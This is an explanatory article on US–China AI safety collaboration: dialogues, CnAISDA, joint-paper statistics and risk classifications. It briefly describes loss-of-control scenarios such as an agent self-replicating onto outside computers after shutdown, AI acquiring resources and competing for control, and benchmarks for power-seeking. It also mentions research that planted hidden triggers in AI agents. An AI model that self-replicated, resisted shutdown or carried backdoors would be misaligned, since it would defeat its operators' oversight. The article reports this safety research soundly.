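# Scientific collaboration between Chinese and American researchers on AI safety

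## What does collaboration on AI safety between China and the United States consist of?

Researchers in China and the United States collaborate on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) by writing papers together, meeting in unofficial dialogues, and contributing to common assessments and vocabularies of AI risk. Their governments have done far less together. Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in May 2024, in Geneva, and the two presidents did not agree to resume an official dialogue until May 2026, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) recount in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Both governments see AI as central to their wider rivalry, and researchers have to collaborate within that rivalry.

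### Terms

AI safety means research and practice aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. A typical example is testing whether a chatbot will help a user make a dangerous chemical. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, was a frontier model when the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025.

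Loss of control is harder to define, but it broadly means that people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent might copy itself onto outside computers and keep running after its operators have shut down the original.

American and Chinese experts have each defined loss of control over AI. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024, since extended) describes a context in which humans "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", and lists deception, self-improvement and self-replication among the possible causes. The Chinese definition, written by a scholar of military law, appears in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It similarly counts a system as out of control if people cannot effectively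 oversee it and intervene, but it also includes a system that fails to run in line with the objectives people intended. On that reading, a model pursuing the wrong goal is already out of control, even if an operator could still switch it off.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that scholars have not settled on one usage of "cooperation", and uses the word for both collaboration and coordination. Collaboration is the joint pursuit of a shared goal, as when the American and British AI safety institutes tested models together. Coordination is looser, and requires only that the parties acknowledge a shared view, or agree on common goals and then pursue them separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common aims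 for AI without undertaking any joint work. By this distinction, the two definitions of loss of control are a product of coordination, because the experts meet to choose terms but each side writes its own entries.

### Channels

Joint papers are the easiest form of collaboration to count. A joint paper has at least one author at an American institution and one at an institution in China, whatever the authors' nationality. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write together more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and remained so through 2022, the last year covered. But most AI safety research comes from Americans who have no foreign co-author. The paper by Bucknall and colleagues has authors from Oxford, Stanford, Harvard, Berkeley, Carnegie and elsewhere,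 but none who lists an institution in China.

A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of experts from rival countries, held without government negotiators. The longest-running one on AI brings together CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. It began in October 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues, who work on the Chinese side of it. It covers AI in national security, so the participants include defence and foreign-policy specialists as well as technical experts. The dialogue is privately funded. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 China Focus prize essay by Yaqi Li, names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders, and credits private funding with the dialogue's survival through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. That is a reasonable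 inference, though nobody can check whether the dialogue would also have survived on government money. A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading computer scientists to discuss mainly technical questions.

The remaining channel consists of shared assessments, which set out what is known about a risk, and classifications, which sort risks into named categories by cause, kind of harm, or both. Some of these documents have contributors or signatories from both countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists contributors from Concordia AI in Beijing and from Carnegie and the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025, 88 researchers from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research.

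The Brookings and Tsinghua CISS glossaries are two separate texts set side by side. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two teams proposed 20 terms connected with AI risk at the twelfth round of their dialogue, in Munich in February 2025, and then each defined nine of them. Comparing the glossaries can show where the two sides differ, but neither side is committed to the other's definitions, and Brookings adds that none of its own is official.

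### Institutions

CISS is the Chinese institution closest to diplomacy. Its leader is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab does technical work. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a procedure for monitoring and managing the risks of advanced models, with results from tests on Chinese and foreign systems. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by the same three writers in AI Frontiers, describes this work and notes that the lab ran its tests on Inspect, software from the British government's AI institute. The lab's use of Inspect suggests that methods spread even between institutions that do not formally work together.

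The lab's partner on the framework was Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that Brian Tse founded after being affiliated with an Oxford research centre. Concordia holds an annual safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and co-writes reports with foreign partners. It also explains Chinese policy in an English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, whose writers include Wagner and Lindblad (2026). In July 2026 it released a second version of a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models.

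The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank like Brookings, studies Chinese AI policy using Chinese-language sources and fieldwork. In 2025 it published a report with Concordia and an Oxford group on AI safety as a global public good. The Safe AI Forum, a small American organisation, convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety. University groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Belfer Center at Harvard, mostly supply authors and expertise. Stanford houses DigiChina, a project that follows Chinese technology policy.

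### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies responsible for reducing AI risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, but had no such institute.

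Singer and colleagues use interviews and Chinese documents to reconstruct how CnAISDA, China's AI safety institute, came about. At a conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists spoke warmly of founding such an institute. In July, the Communist Party leadership set the goal of a system for supervising AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then began competing to become the institute, and websites appeared that purported to represent it. In November 2024, the US Commerce Department convened an international network of safety institutes whose ten founding members did not include China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) attributes China's absence at least partly to its lack of an institute. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

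It turned out to be a grouping of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- two research bodies linked to the industry ministry: the China Center for Information Industry Development, and CAICT, short for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

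Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA "more of a coalition" than an agency. In 2025, they found that it had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own, and that it used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. The British institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models, although several of its members did. Its main job was to represent China in conversations abroad, and its website was only in English.

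Singer and colleagues think this form was chosen because it spared the government from picking a winner among rival institutions. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* says it was chosen because Chinese research institutions lacked a common leadership on safety, and perhaps because the government had not decided what it wanted. Both explanations could be true, since a government that is undecided has good reason to avoid picking winners.

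CnAISDA is loosely structured, but all eight of its members work under state supervision, as DigiChina notes, some more closely than others. CAICT and the industry centre are close to the ministry. The universities are less so, but their presidents are generally Party officials. Fu Ying has said that CnAISDA had government support from the start, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, later confirmed this publicly. In 2025 it was still unclear which part of the government CnAISDA answers to. The practical worry for foreign partners, as China Focus states, is whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent analysis or the state's position. Their closeness to the state also makes these partners worth talking to if the aim is to reach Chinese policymakers.

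CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). It has not become a regulator. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* (mid-2026) lists it among many Chinese bodies with a stake in AI safety and finds that Beijing still has no body with clear powers to evaluate frontier risks.

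### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and is part of the ordinary terms for national security and cybersecurity. DigiChina observes that the word clearly refers to AI safety at the international summits, but inside China it carries both meanings. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter ChinAI, translates it as "Safety/Security".

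Even an accurate translation of *anquan* can mislead. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out *anquan* assessments, which Singer and colleagues explain focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. An American who reads "safety assessment" will probably imagine something else. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risk, but warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

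Not every use of the word is a euphemism for censorship, however. In the document it presented in Paris, CnAISDA asks for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, which is AI safety in the sense most American researchers would recognise. Readers therefore have to check which risks a given text covers. CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders wanted to stress safety abroad and development at home.

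### Three claims about what the work achieves

Supporters of this cooperation tend to argue that joint work builds trust and knowledge, that shared classifications make agreement easier, and that open exchange sustains both. These are causal claims, and evidence could count against any of them.

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, expects dialogue on the ethics of AI to help build mutual trust. His colleague Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, says more modestly that expert exchanges reduce misunderstanding. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He argues that dialogue can instead build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks. If Chinese officials say that they take a danger very seriously, the Americans cannot simply believe them, but a detailed discussion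 often makes clear whether those officials have thought hard about it, though they may still do nothing about it. If Sheehan is right, a dialogue may teach the two sides something useful even if it leaves them as suspicious as before.

The case for shared classifications is that governments cannot agree about a danger until they can describe it in terms both understand. China Focus argues that common vocabulary and joint technical work prepare for policy that may come later, when politics allows. This is plausible, but it has mostly not happened yet. A precise definition can also reveal a disagreement that a vague word had hidden, which improves understanding but does not necessarily bring a deal closer.

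In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies endorsed open exchange and condemned "academic barriers", according to *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*, a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The societies were aggrieved that a leading AI conference had recently cited an American sanctions list in barring certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers. Sheehan, who also favours engagement, wants sharing to stay "limited and strategic". Much of the existing contact is not open. Xiao describes Track II dialogues that have "continued quietly", and CnAISDA held its July meeting behind closed doors. Openness probably matters most for joint papers, which depend on conferences, visas and ordinary academic contact, and less for a few dozen experts who already know one another.

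## How much do Chinese and American researchers publish together, and on what?

About 3% of the papers presented in December 2025 at the leading AI research conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), have authors at both American and Chinese institutions. In *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*, WIRED counted 141 such papers among 5,290, compared with 134 among 4,497 in 2024. These papers cover all of AI. The data that Bucknall and colleagues published on AI safety alone end in 2022, before most of the models that safety researchers now study existed.

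WIRED calls the level of collaboration "fairly constant", which accurately describes the number of joint papers. But the conference grew by 18% between the two years while joint papers grew by only 5%, so their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. If joint papers had grown as fast as the conference, there would have been about 158 of them, 17 more than there were. That difference could easily be due to chance, and two years are too few to show a trend. The count also predates the conference's 2026 dispute over sanctioned Chinese institutions.

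To count the papers, the journalist Will Knight had Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, write a script that searched each paper's author field for American and Chinese institutions. He made sure he could go through the results in each of Codex's reports, and he checked as many as he could by hand. He gives no error rate and no total for either country. Checking by hand is a good way to remove false matches, but it is less likely to find joint papers the script missed, for instance because an author used an unusual name for a laboratory. The true number is therefore probably somewhat higher than 141.

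It also covers only the conference's main track, which accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models. A good deal of safety research consists of benchmarks, so the count may miss much of the joint work on safety.

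### Longer and broader counts

Most joint papers appear outside NeurIPS. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University runs a tool that counts AI papers by the countries of their authors' organisations. The news site Rest of World used it to count about 46,000 joint papers by Chinese and American AI researchers over a decade, according to OODA Loop's *Despite tensions, U.S.-China AI research collaborations are alive and well*. Chinese researchers' next most frequent partners were in Britain, with about 19,000. The Chinese-American total averages 4,600 papers a year, far more than WIRED's 141, because the tool draws on six research platforms, while WIRED looked at one conference that rejects three-quarters of submissions.

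Joint work on AI has not always followed the trend in the rest of science. ETO found that joint AI papers rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021. Japanese government analysts cited by ETO found that joint American and Chinese papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, the first fall in 28 years, while international papers in general rose by 7%. ETO warns that the two sets of data may not be exactly comparable. It also points out that 3% was a small rise compared with earlier years, and that AI research as a whole was booming at the time. Joint papers were therefore probably already a shrinking share of AI research in 2021.

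*Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (Kitajima and Okamura, 2023) covers the longer history across 19 disciplines, from mathematics to art. It uses data from OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works, and measures how far apart two countries are by the Jaccard distance. This is the share of papers with an author in either country that do not have authors in both. It is 0 if the two countries write every paper together and 1 if they write none together. By this measure, the United States and China moved closer rapidly, then moved apart in recent years. Several earlier studies cited in the paper put the start of the possible decline in collaboration at about 2019.

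Kitajima and Okamura then repeated the analysis by following researchers instead of papers. A researcher who lists only a Chinese university one year and only an American one the next counts as a flow of knowledge from China to the United States. A researcher who lists both universities in both years counts as a flow in each direction, even without moving. They again found convergence followed by divergence, which makes it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of how scientists share credit on papers. However, they retrieved their data in May 2023 from OpenAlex, which they acknowledge may be less accurate than commercial databases. A count of papers also cannot show why the countries moved apart.

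More recent statistics mostly compare the two countries' separate outputs. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as AI News summarises it, puts China ahead in publication volume and share of citations. China had 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, likewise find that China has become the largest contributor to NeurIPS and is growing faster than anywhere else. This growth affects how counts of joint papers should be read, because two countries that each publish more will tend to write more papers together, even if their researchers are no keener to collaborate than before.

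### Adjusting for the size of each country's output

Salton's measure corrects for size. It divides the number of joint papers by the square root of the product of the two countries' totals:

S = J / √(A × C)

Here J is the number of joint papers, A is the number of papers with at least one author at an American institution, and C is the number with at least one author at an institution in China. Joint papers count toward both A and C. S is 0 if there are no joint papers and 1 if every paper from either country is joint. If J, A and C all double, S stays the same. S is the geometric mean of the share of American papers with a Chinese co-author and the share of Chinese papers with an American one.

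WIRED gives the number of joint papers (J) but not the totals for American papers (A) or Chinese papers (C), so its figures give only a minimum for S, which is J divided by the square root of A × C. Adding A and C counts each joint paper twice, so their sum is at most 5,290 + 141, or 5,431. For a given sum, the product of A and C is largest when they are equal, here about 2,716 each, so S is at least 141 / 2,716, or about 0.052.

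A proper estimate needs the countries' totals, and the available data supply these only roughly. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics, lists 12,046 for China and 9,058 for the United States. These cannot be papers, because the same page has only 5,275 accepted papers in all. They are evidently author entries, so that a paper with six authors in China adds six to China's figure. Of the entries for the eight countries listed, China has 46% and the United States 35%. Applying those shares to WIRED's 5,290 papers gives about 2,440 Chinese papers and 1,830 American ones, and so:

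S ≈ 141 / √(2,440 × 1,830) ≈ 141 / 2,113 ≈ 0.067

On these assumptions, about 6% of the Chinese papers have an American co-author and about 8% of the American ones have a Chinese co-author. The Jaccard distance is about 0.97, so researchers in the two countries still write the great majority of their NeurIPS papers separately.

Leaving out the smaller countries makes both estimated totals too high, but treating shares of authors as shares of papers probably makes them too low, since a paper counts towards a country if even one of its authors is there. The result does not depend much on the exact totals, because S would reach 0.1 only if their geometric mean fell to 1,410, a third below the estimate.

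S can fall even if nobody stops collaborating. If China's output rises by 60% while American output and the number of joint papers stay the same, S falls by about a fifth, because the square root of 1.6 is about 1.26. A report of declining collaboration may therefore mean that researchers are writing fewer papers together, or only that Chinese researchers are writing many more without American partners. Only a fall in joint papers suggests that something has broken existing partnerships.

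### Whose papers are they?

A paper counts as joint if its authors list both Chinese and American institutions. A paper by a Chinese doctoral student at an American university and their American supervisor therefore counts as American. If the student then takes a job in Beijing, the next paper by the same two people counts as joint. Katherine Gorman, a spokesperson for NeurIPS, told WIRED that students and advisers often continue to collaborate long after the student leaves the university.

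Counting by affiliation thus misses a lot of contact between Chinese and American people. KrASIA, a news site that covers Asian technology, reports that American companies and institutions rely heavily on talent from China. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues studied about 5 million AI papers and found that researchers move in both directions between the two countries. If more Chinese graduates stayed in the United States, there might be fewer joint papers but more mixed teams.

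Papers from multinational companies are also hard to classify. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) names a team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as one of 11 leading Chinese groups in safety research. But Concordia leaves ByteDance off its map of the groups' locations, because researchers based in the United States did the relevant work. The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, listed the team's paper on unlearning (removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model) among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. That paper could be counted as Chinese because of the company's headquarters, or as American because of where the researchers worked. If an American university were also involved, it could even count as joint, despite having no author in China.

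Hong Kong causes a similar difficulty. Praas and colleagues list it separately from China. Paper Copilot probably counts it as part of China, because Hong Kong is not among its leading countries even though the Chinese University of Hong Kong alone has 439 author entries, almost as many as all of Australia. A paper by researchers in Berkeley and Hong Kong may therefore count as a US-China collaboration in one dataset but not in another.

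Counts also differ in how they divide credit. Full counting gives a country one whole paper if at least one author works there. Fractional counting splits the credit, so a paper with three authors in China and one in the United States adds three-quarters to China's total and one-quarter to America's. Kitajima and Okamura use full counting. Bucknall and colleagues do too, so an American paper with Chinese and British co-authors appears under both China and Britain.

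Salton's measure only works with full counts. If the two countries write 100 papers, all joint and with equal numbers of authors from each side, the full totals are 100 each and S is 1, as it should be. The fractional totals are 50 each, which would give an S of 2, but a measure of overlap should not exceed 1.

Even a perfect count of joint papers would not show who did the work. A joint paper may come from an equal partnership, or from a team in Shanghai with an American adviser who commented on a draft. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites research arguing that who leads a Chinese-American project strongly affects how its results spread and get used. Concordia looks at the last two or three names on each paper, since these authors probably guided the research. Applying the same test to joint papers would give a rough idea of which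 side leads them, though some teams don't follow this convention for author order.

### Which papers count as safety research?

Standard classifications of AI research do not help much in finding safety papers. Li and colleagues, for instance, sort 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences into general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web search and information retrieval. Safety is not a separate category, and safety papers could fall under several of these. Anyone counting them has to choose their own criteria, and that choice can change the count considerably.

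Concordia's 2024 report explains more clearly than most which papers it counted. It collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only those on large models or on AI models for scientific research, and acknowledges that this excluded many relevant papers on smaller models. It also left out research on protecting a model's data or its weights (the numerical values a model learns in training), but included research on attacks that make a model misbehave.

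By this definition, Chinese researchers produced nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month in the six months before the report, up from an average of six a month in the seven months before that. With only about 130 papers in total, a few busy groups could account for much of the rise. To count as one of the 11 leading groups, a group needed only one researcher who was among the last two or three authors on at least three papers. Most of the groups were at universities, and most were in Beijing or Shanghai.

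The most common subject was alignment, or making AI systems pursue the aims people want them to. Many papers also studied robustness, or how well a model withstands attempts to make it fail. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat, for example, planted hidden triggers in AI agents and found that they could often compromise agents that shop online or use software tools. Other teams wrote tests for dangerous behaviour. Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions in categories that include biological and chemical harm and cyberattacks. A benchmark from Tianjin University tests whether models seek power or cooperate with other AI systems.

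Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, was rare, partly because researchers often do it on smaller models, which Concordia excluded. A later issue of Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, titled *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, features Chinese papers on interpretability, the security of AI agents and AI for science.

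Monthly output of frontier safety papers in China rose by roughly 60% from June 2025 to April 2026, according to Concordia's 2026 report, which Wagner and Lindblad announced on 14 July. The figure appears in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Korea Times column by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg Opinion. According to the same column, only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year.

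Some of the 60% growth in Chinese safety papers over ten months would probably have happened without any new interest in safety, because AI research is expanding everywhere. KrASIA reports that submissions to NeurIPS rose by 38% in 2025. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of paper, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, safety papers have increased fast enough to suggest that safety is becoming a larger share of Chinese AI research.

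ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* also describes technical safety research as growing, but says that independent safety work in China has "basically no money". People who want to work on AI safety full-time have few options beyond poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of other positions. As a result, most of the Chinese partners available to Americans will be at universities, state-backed laboratories or companies.

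Concordia's figures do not show whether joint safety papers grew as well. Its 2024 dataset included a paper if the Chinese contribution was large enough, whether or not foreigners had also contributed. If the 2026 figure uses a similar rule, joint papers could have grown by more than the overall 60%, or not at all. Bucknall and colleagues do count joint safety papers, but they excluded 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. They rank China as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner, but the amount of joint work could still be modest, because most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

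The closest recent evidence is WIRED's finding that joint papers across all of AI grew by 5% in a year. If safety research follows the same trend, joint safety papers are growing much more slowly than China's own safety papers. That is only a guess, since safety researchers might be more inclined than others to look for partners abroad. Somebody could test it fairly easily by checking which papers in Concordia's database of Chinese safety research list an American institution.

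### What does joint work on safety contain?

Microsoft Research Asia linked Chinese and American research long before AI safety became a field of its own. Bill Gates set up the laboratory in 1998, and its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Bucknall and colleagues consider it the most prominent American venture of its kind in Chinese AI software. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, in which signals can skip some layers. This made much deeper networks practical to train, and the technique spread throughout AI. Researchers in China did this work with an American company's money, though nobody can know whether they would have had the same idea elsewhere.

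More recently, the laboratory has worked on safety. Concordia describes two preprints by the laboratory's Societal AI team. In one, written with the University of Science and Technology of China, the researchers proposed ways to control the misuse of AI in science, particularly in chemistry, and built a benchmark for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system do something harmful. Other researchers can use the benchmark to compare models, including models developed later.

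The team wrote the other preprint with the International Digital Economy Academy, a Chinese research institute. It builds on Constitutional AI, a method developed by the American company Anthropic in which a written set of principles guides a model's training. The researchers built a library of safety guidelines and added guidelines from it to the user's prompt so that the model could use them when it answered. The American contribution was an idea that the team could take from published work without an American joining the project.

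Both preprints count as Chinese by the laboratory's location and as partly American by its owner. WIRED's script might have classed Microsoft Research Asia as either, depending on how a paper listed the affiliation. Ownership is probably a weaker sign of collaboration between the two countries than it seems. A researcher at Microsoft in Beijing may have American colleagues and access to American know-how, but may also have no more contact with American safety researchers than a professor at a Beijing university.

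Concordia also lists a paper in which an international team, including a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, examined the risks of using AI agents in science and suggested safeguards. Misuse of AI in science is a natural subject for cooperation because a weapon developed with an AI system's help could threaten any country. But testing whether a model can help make such a weapon may involve information that governments want to keep secret.

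Some joint work doesn't appear in counts of papers. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation set up under a United Nations framework, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI and large language models. According to Concordia, people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote or reviewed them, along with people from the Chinese companies Baidu, Tencent, iFLYTEK and Ant Group. Employees of Ant Group, a financial technology company, wrote most of the standard on language models. The standard on generative AI includes five tests for "excessive agency", meant to prevent a system from causing unintended consequences.

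This is one of the few cases where the division of labour is partly visible. A Chinese company did most of the drafting for one of the standards, and companies from both countries are listed as contributors. That could make a standard easier to accept abroad, but commenting on a draft does not commit a company to following it. A reviewer's name on the document is weak evidence that the company agrees with it, and weaker evidence that the company has changed how it tests its own models.

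Counting only conference papers understates how much Chinese and American experts produce together, especially on policy. It leaves out the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of existing evidence by contributors from both countries and elsewhere. It also leaves out the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue's glossary, which China Focus says first appeared in August 2024 and was last updated in January 2026. A database of scientific papers would not normally include the glossary.

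### Does working together add anything?

AlShebli and colleagues found that AI research by the two countries had more impact when they collaborated than when they worked separately. This is probably the best evidence that joint work is worthwhile, but it covers all of AI, and more impact doesn't necessarily mean safer AI. Some of the advantage may also arise because strong researchers attract foreign partners more easily, and because a paper with authors in two countries has colleagues in both who might cite it.

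In safety research, a Chinese partner may supply language skills or local knowledge that an American team lacks. Shanghai AI Lab built FLAMES, a benchmark that tests models for harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony, and researchers at Tianjin University studied whether one can control a model's alignment across languages. An American team would struggle to do this work well without native speakers. American universities already have many Chinese speakers, though, so they may need a partner more for its familiarity with how people in China currently use AI than for the language itself.

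Computing power is scarcer in China, and an American partner could in principle provide it. But American export controls on advanced chips are meant to limit China's access to it, as Bucknall and colleagues note. Joint projects that need only modest computing, such as writing test questions or analysing a small model, mostly avoid this problem.

Chinese and American researchers already use each other's models and methods without writing papers together. WIRED found that 292 of the 2025 NeurIPS papers with authors at Chinese institutions featured the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, which researchers at Google invented. Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta, was a key element in 106 of those 292. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in 63 papers with authors at American organisations. WIRED's figures for Llama and Qwen together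 exceed its count of joint papers, so at this conference researchers used each other's models more often than they wrote together. Safety researchers in either country can test these models without asking anybody in the other. They are more likely to need a partner for information that developers do not release, such as some test results or an account of which safeguards failed and why.

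## Do the two countries sort and rank AI risks in the same way?

Chinese and American experts sort AI risks into broadly similar categories, but the two governments prioritize them differently. Chinese official documents now mention most of the dangers that worry American safety researchers, including loss of control. But China's binding rules still deal mainly with political and social harms, such as deepfakes of its leaders or chatbots that make people psychologically dependent.

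### How researchers build a risk classification

A risk classification needs rules for what belongs in each category. Regulators can use the classification to decide what developers must test for, and researchers can use it to find little-studied dangers. It also helps laboratories in different countries exchange test results, because each needs to know which danger the other tested for.

The AI Risk Repository (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a public database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows how researchers can build a classification out of existing ones. The team searched academic databases for earlier classifications and chose which to include using rules set in advance. They asked the people who wrote those documents what else to read, then checked the works that each document cited and the later works that cited it. This gave them 43 documents, and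 by March 2025 they had added 22 more, for a total of 65 classifications containing 1,612 risks.

The team started with the existing classification that best fit the risks and changed its categories whenever a risk fit none of them. They ended up making two schemes because some authors had sorted risks by high-level cause, such as people creating dangerous AI by mistake, while others had listed particular hazards, such as poor training data.

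The causal scheme classifies each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes it), intention (whether the outcome is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (whether it occurs before or after deployment). Each of the three also has an "other" option for unclear cases, so there are 27 possible combinations.

The domain scheme sorts risks by subject. It has seven domains, which the team divided into 24 subdomains:

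- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction, including overreliance on AI
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations.

The original documents attribute 41% of the risks to AI systems and 39% to humans. They place 62% after deployment and only 13% before it. These figures reflect what people have written about and don't show which risks are likely or serious. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covers 19. So if a Chinese document omits a danger that an American one includes, the two may simply be about different topics.

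Slattery and colleagues also found that the same word, such as "privacy", means different things in different classifications. Their repository can help people in both countries compare terms, but it is not joint work, since none of its ten authors lists an institution in China.

### Four schemes now in use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, meaning harms to society as a whole. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations compiled the report (Liu and Yuan, 2026, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*). Some of them work at Chinese and American institutions.

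Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes organising the renewed official dialogue around these three groups. She puts AI-enabled hacking and biological weapons under misuse, and testing methods and incident reporting under malfunction. Systemic risks include the effects of AI on children, jobs and education, which she thinks may be the least politically sensitive subjects. She attributes misuse to "nonstate actors", which makes it easier for the two governments to discuss but leaves out anything the governments might do to each other.

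China's main official scheme is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes the country's cybersecurity standards. TC260 published the first version in September 2024. The second version, published in September 2025, has a more detailed classification and new principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the work, and research institutes and companies took part.

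TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides AI risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, application risks from its use, and derivative risks from its wider effects. In the Chinese text, application risks take up about six pages, inherent risks three, and derivative risks two, while an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents takes up nine. The official English version uses "secondary" for the third class in one heading and "derivative" in another, although the Chinese word is the same in both, so an English reader could easily mistake them for two different classes.

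Each version has treated loss of control more seriously than the last. In 2024 TC260 said only that it could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control one of its principles, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In the preface to the 2026 version, TC260 says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better ones, and calls for "attention and vigilance" in case this outruns human control. MIRI, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes this call in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they do not show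 how much weight Chinese officials give to this risk.

Senior Chinese officials have adopted the framework's vocabulary. Xi Jinping spoke of "intrinsic and derivative risks" in July 2026, The Straits Times reports. A foreign ministry spokesperson used almost the same words in September, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). To understand what a Chinese official means by an AI risk, American negotiators could reasonably start with TC260's definitions.

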